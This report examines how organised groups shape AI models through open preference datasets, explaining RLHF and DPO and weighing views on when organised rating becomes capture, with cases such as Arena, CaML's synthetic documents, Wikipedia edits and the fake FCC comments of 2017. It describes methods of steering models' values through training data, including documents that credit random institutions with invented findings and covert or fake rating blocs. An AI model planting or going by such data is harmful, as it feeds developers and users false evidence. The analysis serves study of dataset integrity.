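# Advocacy and value capture in open preference datasets

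## How ratings in an open dataset shape a model

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments of which AI answer to a prompt is better. Developers use these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, towards the answers people like, and to test the results. A dataset is open when its makers publish it for others to download and reuse. Some open datasets also accept judgments from anyone. Companies, campaigning groups and governments have a reason to contribute to these in bulk, because ratings cost little to produce and very large numbers of people now ask chatbots about abortion, nuclear power or disputed borders.

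### A single judgment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the chatbot prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how people's preferences differ. One possible answer offers the comfort of the person's faith, while another leaves religion out and mentions that healing takes time. A rater reads both and picks one, and that pick, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is a preference judgment. Because neither answer is factually wrong, the choice records something about the rater, roughly whether they want religious comfort from a machine.

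### From judgments to a trained model

The usual route from judgments to a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out its steps. Developers begin with a model that can already write and follow requests. They have it produce pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose between them. The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

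$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 0.85 means that about 70% of raters choose the higher-scoring answer. To fit the formula to the dataset, the developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten chose the religious answer for the grieving user, fitting pushes its score to about 0.85 above the secular answer's. The formula doesn't take into account who the raters were or why they chose as they did.

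The reward model must also score answers that nobody rated. It applies the patterns it learned to new prompts, so a bias learned from ratings of answers about bereavement may also affect its scores for answers to questions about divorce or illness.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for its starting point. The training looks for the π that maximises

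$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities for its answers move away from their starting values. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that change, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on a single high-scoring reply.

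The size of β also determines how strongly a majority of raters affects the model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose that only a religious and a secular answer were possible, that the starting model gave each half the time, and that raters preferred the religious one seven to three. With β at 1, the trained model gives the religious answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds of a religious answer rise to roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates the optimum, but a weak penalty can turn a modest majority of raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, which is one reason small groups can matter on divided topics.

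Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They solve for the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a quantity that developers can minimise directly, with y_w for the answer a rater chose and y_l for the one the rater rejected:

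$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Each judgment pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. DPO needs considerably less computing than RLHF, but it gives no more protection against a lopsided set of raters.

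### Who does the rating

Anyone can contribute judgments to an open-enrolment dataset, while a recruited-panel dataset includes only judgments from people its makers selected and, usually, paid. Each has a steward, the person or body that runs the dataset, sets its rules and decides who rates what.

OpenAssistant was an open-enrolment project that relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how contributors wrote prompts, replied in the role of the assistant and ranked one another's replies. They earned points, levels and leaderboard places for their work. A small number of enthusiasts supplied a significant part of the data.

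Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, requires much less of people. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe it as a website open to all, where a visitor types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. In return, visitors use the models for free. The site also applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, but it scores each model instead of each answer, and it publishes the ranking.

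The French government runs an arena that requires no account and does not pay its users. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), the state built it because French is scarce in existing collections. About 89% of the arena's data is in French. The government openly set out to change whose preferences are available for training.

Recruited panels give the steward more control over the mix of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues hired English speakers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. They set up 33 separate country studies so that the most active workforces would not dominate the sample, and they linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. They say the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

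Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and better recruitment cannot fix this. A religious rater shown four secular answers, for example, cannot choose a religious one. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed the Community Alignment dataset to address this. On a set of everyday prompts, four answers drawn from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. When the researchers told a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and they used this method to collect the dataset.

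OpenAI's CoVal dataset records reasons as well as choices. Participants ranked four answers to a contested prompt, then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10, and could add their own. On whether universal basic income would help the American economy, they favoured evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoVal* that the condensed version of the dataset often reflects the dominant views in the participant pool.

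| Dataset | Contributors | Size | Recruitment and reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | over 13,500 | 161,443 messages; 461,292 quality ratings | open to volunteers; points and leaderboards | Köpf and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | about 90,000 by January 2024 | about 240,000 votes by January 2024 | open to all; free use of models | Chiang and colleagues |
| compar:IA | over 300,000 visitors by February 2026 | over 250,000 votes | open to all; free use of models | Termignon and colleagues |
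| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Prolific; £9 an hour | Kirk and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | data-labelling platform; 28 to 90 US dollars an hour | Zhang and colleagues |
| CoVal | about 1,000 in 19 countries | 986 prompts; about 15,000 criteria | panel of people able to read English | Hitzig and colleagues |

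Open enrolment collects far more ratings. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's co-founder Angelopoulos put its total at more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, several hundred times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

### Where the ratings go

Many developers who train models on open preference data did not help collect it. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the set under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA used the commercially usable part in the human-feedback training of three of its language models. The same release was used for *mR3* (2025), a family of multilingual reward models that other developers can apply. A bias in a few months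 of votes on one website could therefore affect all of these models.

NVIDIA's reward models are now language models that write out a comparison of two answers before scoring them, instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites evidence that this makes them harder to game. Training still rewards them for matching the human ranking, so they learn the raters' leanings. How much of those leanings remains is less clear, because the company mixed the Arena votes with other preference data and, for *Nemotron 3 Super*, also steered the reward model with written principles on subjects such as safety, which don't depend on the votes.

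Ratings can influence a model without anyone copying the votes. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took prompts from Arena and another public collection, used a different company's model to generate several answers to each, and trained on the answer that a reward model picked. The new model therefore learned to imitate whatever kind of answer the reward model had been trained to favor. Arena also shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site to help them improve those models, under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

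Ratings can also change a company's written rules for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the study behind CoVal, in which the company compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the document, then adopted some and set others aside.

The use of smaller datasets is hard to trace. Termignon and colleagues counted 778 people who had requested access to the French data on one hosting site. Only 25 answered a survey about how they used it, and about a third of those reported training models.

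### Blocs and capture

A dataset can become skewed without anyone planning it. In January 2024, English accounted for 77% of Arena's conversations, Chinese for 5% and each other language for less than 2%. In the 2025 release, according to *mR3*, English had fallen to 52% and Polish was second with 10%, although well under 1% of the world's people speak Polish. The site may simply have become popular in Poland, but nobody could tell from the count alone whether that or a campaign was the cause.

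A campaign would involve a bloc, which is a set of contributors who coordinate their ratings for a cause or sponsor, openly or not. A religious charity might ask its members to spend an evening on Arena choosing the answers that treat faith with respect, and say so on its website. Astroturfing is the presentation of a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public support, for example when a sponsor pays for votes and passes them off as the choices of ordinary visitors. Value capture means that data meant to represent a wider public carries the values of a narrower group. People disagree about what is enough to count as value capture.

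In this report, "value capture" refers to the capture of a dataset. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term for the capture of a person's or an institution's outlook, when they adopt a simplified metric, such as a step count or a citation score, as their own value.

There are four views on when organised contribution to an open preference dataset stops being legitimate participation and becomes capture. On the first, it is ordinary participation, as legitimate as a petition or a drive to get supporters to the polls. On the second, a bloc may rate as much as it likes provided it does not hide who organised or paid for the effort. A third, stricter view is that over-representation is capture even when every contributor is honest, because a model learns from the proportions in the data regardless of the contributors' motives. On the fourth, capture occurs when the dataset's stewards, who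 write the rules and choose the raters, come to serve a narrow interest.

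## The view that organised contribution is ordinary participation

Charities ask their members to answer government consultations, write to newspapers and vote, and few people would discount a letter because somebody suggested writing it. Defenders of organised contribution see no reason to treat ratings differently when a charity asks its members to spend an evening rating AI answers. They argue that if a steward lets anyone contribute, a group that contributes in large numbers is only doing what the steward invited everyone to do.

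### The pluralist defence

This argument draws on pluralism, the school of political theory that treats competition between organised groups as a normal part of democracy. James Madison gave an early version in 1787 in *Federalist No. 10*, an essay written to win support for the American constitution. Madison distrusted factions, which he defined as groups whose shared interest or passion sets them against other citizens' rights or the common good. He thought their causes could be removed only by abolishing liberty, which would do more harm than the factions themselves, or by giving everyone the same opinions, which was impossible. He favoured a large republic because it would contain so many interests that no single one could easily become an oppressive majority.

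Later pluralists viewed organised groups more favourably. David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that people organise when some change disturbs their established way of life, and that officials act with restraint partly because they know that people they provoke may organise. Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961) and found that the people with influence over urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations differed largely from one area to the next.

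A large open dataset is a little like Madison's republic. Animal charities, farmers, churches and secular groups can all rate answers, and most of them care about only a few subjects. The comparison is weaker on any single subject. Legislators can vote on every bill, including those that do not interest them, but a question about battery cages may attract organised raters from only one side. The other side then gets little protection from the size of the rest of the dataset.

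In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl also asked whether a minority with strong feelings should ever prevail over a majority that hardly cares, and he doubted that any constitutional rule could settle the matter. Pairwise ratings raise the same problem, since a vote records which answer a person chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. Recruiting friends and rating for a whole evening is one of the few ways a contributor can show how strongly they feel.

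### Biases that nobody organised

Defenders of this view reject the implication of "capture" that a dataset was neutral before a campaign began. English dominated Arena's early conversations, and PRISM's sample was mostly white and Western, though nobody campaigned for either outcome.

Indifference can also produce a lopsided result. Suppose 1,000 visitors each compare two answers about keeping hens, one of them longer because it mentions the birds' welfare. A hundred care about hens and choose the longer answer. The other 900 have no opinion on hens, and 60% of them prefer the shorter answer. The welfare answer gets 460 votes and loses, although nobody opposed what it said. In the idealised two-answer case from the bereavement example, with β at 0.1, training turns this 54–46 split into odds of about 5 to 1 against mentioning welfare.

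Now suppose a charity sends 100 supporters, who all choose the welfare answer. That answer wins by 560 votes to 540, and the odds become about 1.4 to 1 in its favour. If the charity sends 300, the vote is 760 to 540 and the odds are about 30 to 1. The first 100 supporters arguably corrected an accident, but the next 200 made a minority's concern close to compulsory, and the arithmetic doesn't show where the correction ended.

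Animals and people not yet born cannot rate answers, so their interests can be represented only by advocates. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, argue that the guidelines companies give to raters leave out compassion for animals. They add that training for helpfulness teaches models to agree with users, who seldom ask about animals and often don't welcome the subject. All three work at Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML, also known as Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a small research group that tries to make AI models take animals' interests into account.

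The view also assumes that the people who care most about a subject often know most about it. Someone who has campaigned on egg production for ten years can tell whether an answer has confused barn eggs with free-range ones, which a passing visitor probably can't. But people who oppose vaccination also care a great deal and have often read widely. Strong interest is a fair guide to knowledge on only some subjects, and the steward can't tell from a bare vote whether the voter's interest reflects knowledge.

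### Projects that run on enthusiasm

Open projects have a practical reason to welcome motivated groups, since few other people will do the work. A small number of enthusiasts supplied much of OpenAssistant's data. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) note that the leading AI companies collect most human feedback and keep it to themselves. They look to open-source software, citizen science and volunteer-written projects for ways to sustain an open alternative. Their proposal centres on feedback loops between users and specialised models, which would give many different groups a reason to support a general pool of open feedback. On this account, self-interest helps sustain an open dataset. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues want diverse contributors, which a campaign by one keen group doesn't provide.

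Catalan speakers' contributions to Common Voice are a less contested example. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched the project in 2017 to collect speech recordings for languages that technology companies neglect. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. Catalan software volunteers promoted the project, and the Catalan government later ran a public campaign urging people to record their voices. By the end of 2023, Catalan and English were among the largest languages in the collection, although only about ten million people speak Catalan.

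Hardly anyone would regard a drive to record more Catalan as capture, partly because Common Voice keeps each language separate. A thousand extra hours of Catalan do not make an English speech recogniser worse. Ratings of answers about battery cages are different, because a model's answer either mentions the hens' welfare or leaves it out, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A language drive can still skew the data. If most of the volunteers came from Barcelona, the resulting software might struggle with Valencian accents.

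### How animal advocates supply data

Animal advocates have done more than advocates for most other causes to build data meant to change how models behave. Some have collected ratings, the only data they have built that resembles the contents of a preference dataset. Others have generated documents for models to read, or edited web pages that AI companies use in training.

Open Paws, a nonprofit that launched in January 2024 to build AI for the animal rights movement, attracted 75 volunteers in its first week. In a funding proposal, it planned to collect feedback from more than 1,000 volunteers on how biased existing models are against animals, share the data openly and campaign for AI companies to use it. It budgeted 45,000 US dollars for the collection and had 25,000 from the Stray Dog Institute, an animal charity funder. The plan may or may not have led to a large volunteer dataset.

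Open Paws used ratings from animal advocates to train and release something close to a reward model, which scores a text by how well it fits the movement's goals and values. Charities can run a draft email or social media post through it before publishing. Its name, "Advocate Preference Model", makes clear whose preferences it contains. Nobody presents the raters as a cross-section of the public, so the model doesn't meet the definition of value capture, however one-sided its scores are. That would change if a developer mixed the ratings into a general dataset and dropped the label.

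Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) works mainly with synthetic documents, which a language model writes on request. Its publications page lists more than 100 datasets and about 200 models, which anyone can inspect. Its researchers also name their funders, who include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

CaML and Sentient Futures, a group that brings people into work on AI and animals, run a public story drive. A visitor to the website types a prompt about animal welfare or digital minds, and a language model writes an essay or story in which AI systems protect non-humans. This takes about thirty seconds and requires no account. Software scores each piece by how strongly it activates patterns the organisers associate with compassion in a small language model. The organisers offered 5,000 US dollars in prizes for the best pieces, and they plan to give the collection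 to AI companies as training material. They are open about this aim, but one person can generate as many stories as they like, so a huge collection could come from very few people.

Another group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, adds sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, tracked 125 of these edits on 115 pages. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper gives the authors' affiliations. The paper replaces company and politician names with codes such as "Supermarket D", and the authors supply the list of edits only on request, so an outsider would find the edits harder to check than CaML's documents.

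### What CaML measured

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes CaML's main experiment. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 3,000 synthetic documents that resembled research summaries and institutional reports. The documents described organisations that considered animal welfare and got better results, but contained no instruction to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

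They then gave both models ANIMA, a 26-question test that CaML designed. An AI judge passes or fails each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it acknowledges evidence that an animal can feel pain, or mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question didn't. Finally, they trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, to see whether the effect would last.

| Further ordinary training | ANIMA score after documents | ANIMA score after questions and answers |
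|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large early effect, but their lead over the questions and answers disappeared after 5,000 further examples. Commercial developers use far more examples than that, though they could also use more documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the comparison was uneven, because the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens (words or pieces of words) and the one trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, about 27 times fewer. They also hadn't checked the AI judge against human experts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same Google model that wrote the documents, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. In a separate test, documents from Gemini led to higher scores than documents from two rival models, which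 is consistent with such a bias but could also mean that Gemini wrote better documents.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the same method to produce documents about urban density, a subject with similar politics. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, and the one trained on the urban density documents scored 44.8%. The animal documents also raised scores on a test of compassion towards people, and the researchers found no significant change on standard safety tests. This is encouraging for the first view because it suggests that a cause can add its concern without pushing out others. However, the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions, and CaML wrote those too.

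The documents' contents fit the picture of ordinary participation less well. One template opens with "recent Berkeley research" that supposedly found that helpful, honest AI systems "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities". The software then picked an institution at random from a list of fifty and added a claim that this institution had confirmed a related finding. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. A charity member who picks an answer on Arena reports a real preference, but a document that credits a random institution with a discovery gives a model false evidence about the world, even if the template is published.

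In a later experiment, Seawell and colleagues tested how ordinary training affects a value that advocates have already added to a model. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on CaML's documents and scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from a larger edition of ANIMA. After training on 5,000 general helpfulness examples from Dolly, a public dataset, the model scored 35.7%. After the same number of coding examples, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the starting score. Helpfulness training also led to the lower score when they used reinforcement learning and the full set of languages, with 15.4% compared with 30.3% after coding.

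So data that nobody designed to oppose animal welfare can still weaken a model's concern for it. This only partly supports the claim that an unorganised sample isn't neutral, because Dolly consists of example answers, not ratings, and the two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models as well as different prompts. The effect also depends on the starting point. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave general instruction training to a base model that had never seen their documents, its score rose from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, probably because it had become better at answering questions in general.

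For the Wikipedia edits, Brazilek and colleagues estimated which training texts most influenced a model's predictions. In one test they paired each animal welfare section with another section of the same article. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about a company's treatment of animals, the advocates' sections made up 68% of the five most influential texts. For questions about the same companies' shops or revenue, the figure was 52%, close to chance. In a second test, on a smaller model, they mixed 118 passages from the edits with 118 unrelated ones from Wikipedia. In each of five runs, the ten most influential texts on animal welfare all came from the edits. Passages with dates and specific commitments, such as a restaurant group's promise to give up eggs from caged hens, had more influence than brief statements of a politician's position. This gives some support to the idea that knowledgeable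 contributors matter most.

Brazilek and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells a user. They did not compare the advocates' writing with animal welfare writing by other people, so the influence may come from the subject rather than the advocates' wording. They argue that large commercial models have already absorbed the edits, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training, but they did not test those models.

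People also screen web text and synthetic documents before they reach a model. *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, an overview by the animal charity Anima International, warns that advocates would fail if they flooded Wikipedia with small edits, since other editors quickly remove material that is irrelevant or poorly sourced. The charity expects AI companies to be just as selective, and concludes that advocates must offer data that a company's researchers would want. It also advises them to focus on preventing cruelty, which most people support, rather than on veganism, which most do not. Pluralists hope competition will produce this kind of moderation. However, visitors to Arena don't have to justify their votes to an editor, so a bloc of raters has less reason to moderate its demands.

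The groups in this case all campaign under their own names, so their record offers no evidence on whether anyone has secretly taken over an open preference dataset. Even a complete absence of known cases would prove little, because a covert bloc's votes look like anyone else's. Organised activity is easier to detect on Wikipedia, which keeps a public history of every edit. Brazilek and colleagues cite research on a small group that took control of the governance of a Wikipedia edition in the former Yugoslavia.

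### Opponents who arrive late

The main objection to this view is that opposing groups may not contribute. Egg farmers, or shoppers who mostly want cheap eggs, may organise less than animal advocates or only start years later. Defenders reply that these groups are also free to recruit raters for an open dataset, and that if they choose not to, they have no more cause for complaint than people who choose not to vote.

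The reply has some force in this case. Meat companies and restaurant chains have ample money and staff, and Open Paws claimed at its launch that the industries it opposes were decades ahead of the animal movement in using AI. CaML also tries to persuade companies in public, with a league table of models. *CompassionBench*, a Faunalytics article in which CaML introduces the table to animal advocates, says openly that the purpose is to put pressure on AI companies. A farmers' union could quickly publish a rival table. Other groups are much less able to organise, which is a large part of the case for the third view.

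Truman's theory gives this view less support. He expected people to organise once something disturbed them, but a change in a chatbot's answers is easy to miss, unlike a new tax or a closed factory. The freedom to join is also of little use to people who don't know there is anything to join. A farmer who notices that a model has begun to bring up hen welfare has no obvious way of learning that a campaign rated answers on a particular website the year before.

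Timing is also a problem. Opponents who reached Arena in August 2025 were too late to affect the release that NVIDIA used to train three of its models, though they could still affect the next one. Whether that is enough depends on how long an early advantage lasts. Anima International warns that once AI systems take over the training of their successors, people may lose their last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future. If that is right, the ratings of a group that organises later may no longer matter. Advocates who contribute now because they fear losing that chance can't consistently tell opponents that there will always be time to join.

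## The view that deception marks the line

The second view accepts that causes may organise but objects to deception. It holds that a bloc of any size is legitimate if its members are real people, rate as they believe and do not hide who organised or paid for them. If a charity announces its rating evening on its website, the steward can choose to count the votes, label them or set them aside. Concealing the evening takes that choice away from the steward.

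The rule is attractive partly because the steward does not have to judge opinions or decide how many votes hen welfare or nuclear power deserves. It also protects people who use the data later. NVIDIA's developers had no contact with the visitors who voted on Arena, so they had to trust that each vote in the release recorded some visitor's preference.

### Four deceptions

A bloc can invent people, use real people's names without their consent, hide its sponsor, or have its members submit ratings they don't believe. In the hen example, a charity's 300 supporters swung the vote. Three hundred votes obtained by any of these deceptions would give the same totals, and so the same trained model. The deceptions differ in which part of the record is false and what a steward can do about it.

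Invented people have no preferences, so their votes carry no information about anyone. One person with a simple program can cast thousands of these votes. Once the steward has found them, the repair is easy, because deleting them doesn't take away anyone's say.

When a bloc votes under real people's names without their consent, the votes are just as empty, but the identities may pass a check. The votes also record an opinion for people who may hold the opposite one. PRISM includes rater profiles, so borrowed identities would distort comparisons between groups such as older and younger people. The problem is smaller on a site where voters give no names.

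When a hidden sponsor recruits raters, every vote can be sincere and still give the false impression that the raters came on their own. A steward who sees 300 new visitors favour nuclear power may conclude that opinion is shifting, when in fact a reactor company has emailed its supporters. Deleting these votes would remove real preferences, so labelling them is probably better.

Insincere ratings come from real people who pick an answer for some reason other than preferring it. They are the hardest to prove, since only the rater knows the real reason for the choice. They may also do damage well beyond their own topic. If raters choose clumsy answers because those answers mention a sponsor's product, the model may learn that people like clumsy writing.

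### The net neutrality comments of 2017

American regulators have met most of these deceptions in public consultations. The largest case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular content or charge for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017. Before the repeal, it invited comments and received more than 22 million, a record. In 2021 the office of the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in *Fake Comments* that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

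| Origin | Comments | Position on the rules | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| campaign funded by the broadband industry | over 8.5 million | repeal | real names without consent; hidden sponsor |
| one 19-year-old student in California | over 7.7 million | keep | invented people |
| unidentified | over 1.6 million | keep | unknown; many addresses outside the United States |
| everyone else | about 4 million | both | none found |

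The fake comments were nearly balanced, with about 9.3 million for keeping the rules and 8.5 million against, but they still distorted the overall level of support. Suppose that three quarters of the 4 million other commenters wanted to keep the rules. Adding the fakes would lower support from 75% to 56%. Evenly matched fraud in a preference dataset would hide a clear majority in the same way, and a developer would train on what looked like a divided public.

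Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent 4.2 million US dollars on the industry's comments, or about 50 cents each. According to an internal document, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that his successor should be able to talk about the large number of supportive comments, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

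The campaign was supposed to find people who agreed with its position. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details and sell them. About 80% of the comments were to come from websites that offer rewards, such as discounted children's films or free trials of male enhancement products, in exchange for personal information. An invitation to join the campaign would appear beside the offer. Nearly every lead generator skipped the invitation and made up the consumers' responses.

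BuzzFeed News, in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, traced a chain of contracts in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The advertising firm said its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. But it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen records posted online in 2016, and taken most of the rest from a list it had supplied for another FCC consultation a year earlier. Years before ChatGPT existed, another company used text-generation software to produce more than a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. One comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

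Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay 4.4 million dollars and change their practices. Three more agreed in 2023 to pay 615,000 dollars (Insurance Journal, 2023). The broadband companies paid no penalty. James's office did not find that they had broken New York law, because it found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud". However, the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and concealed the industry's role.

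This complicates a rule against deception, which has to specify whose deception counts. Each buyer in the chain could point to a supplier's assurance that the commenters had consented. A company that wanted favourable ratings could likewise pay an agency for "genuine raters" without checking that they were genuine. A rule that only forbids the sponsor itself from lying would allow this. James recommended something stricter for public comments. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, she wanted advocacy groups to make sure they had each person's valid consent, and agencies to hold the groups and their vendors more accountable for what they submit.

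The comparison also has a limit, because the danger is greater for datasets. Officials can read a comment, weigh its argument and give a form letter little attention. The Bradley–Terry formula has no such step, so a fake vote counts as much as a real one unless the steward removes it beforehand.

### Large, automated or false

Later in 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended ways to deal with floods of comments. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) defines three kinds of comment, and a single email can be all three. Mass comments arrive in large volumes from members of the public, often with identical wording because somebody organised them. Computer-generated comments have content produced by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did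 not submit them.

ACUS advises agencies to treat mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments differently. Agencies can group identical mass comments and invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures, but should still report the full number. They should flag computer-generated comments or store them separately where feasible. People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous. ACUS does not regard widespread participation, including mass comments, as a problem.

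Much of ACUS's advice fits the second view. False names count against a campaign, but size and shared wording don't. Computer-generated text is less clear-cut, because a resident who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to write a letter expressing exactly what she thinks. The advice doesn't cover hidden sponsors, so a campaign could follow it on all three kinds of comment without telling anyone who paid for the campaign.

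ACUS also declined to say how much weight, if any, an agency should give to the number of comments on each side. Randolph May, a senior fellow who filed a separate statement, endorsed a colleague's warning that the public wrongly treats these consultations as plebiscites. A preference dataset, however, is close to a plebiscite, so two of the remedies don't carry over. An agency can strip the false name from a comment and still use its argument, but a vote has no value without a real voter. Software that groups identical comments would also be useless on votes, because everyone who chooses the same answer submits the same thing.

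Even ACUS's careful wording worried advocacy groups. In an appeal that Free Press published in 2021, they welcomed the effort to separate real comments from fake ones but warned that a draft of the recommendation might still disparage mass comments as disruptive.

### Letters in residents' names

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air regulator for the Los Angeles region, voted 7–5 against rules intended to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink,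 a public affairs consultant, had hired the company but did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the regional gas utility.

One of the emails thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the email and three said they knew nothing about it.

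Three denials out of five are weak evidence because the sample is tiny. Even if the five were a random selection, the true share of unauthorised emails could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They were not, since a person who has never heard of an email may be especially likely to answer an enquiry about it, or to delete the enquiry as spam. The agency said it could draw no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, and says it contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database.

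The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Klink boasted in a sponsored article that the emails made a massive difference, but he was advertising his work. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost.

A second case has better evidence about the letters. In spring 2026, staff at the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator recommended a one-year delay to a proposed rule phasing out gas water heaters, after receiving dozens of letters of concern. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 of the letters came from a software company that uses AI and had been paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. "I never wrote the letter," one resident told the San Francisco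 Chronicle. Green also found that Chevron, a council member, gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against the rule. The council did not say what the money was for, and there is no evidence that it paid for the letters.

On the second view, a steward who wants sponsors named must also decide how far back along the chain of payments the duty to disclose extends, as Chevron's payment shows. A notice reading "paid for by the Bay Area Council" would have been true, but the regulator would not have learned from it about Chevron, an oil company with a refinery in the district. Whether such notices reach the people who need them is a separate problem.

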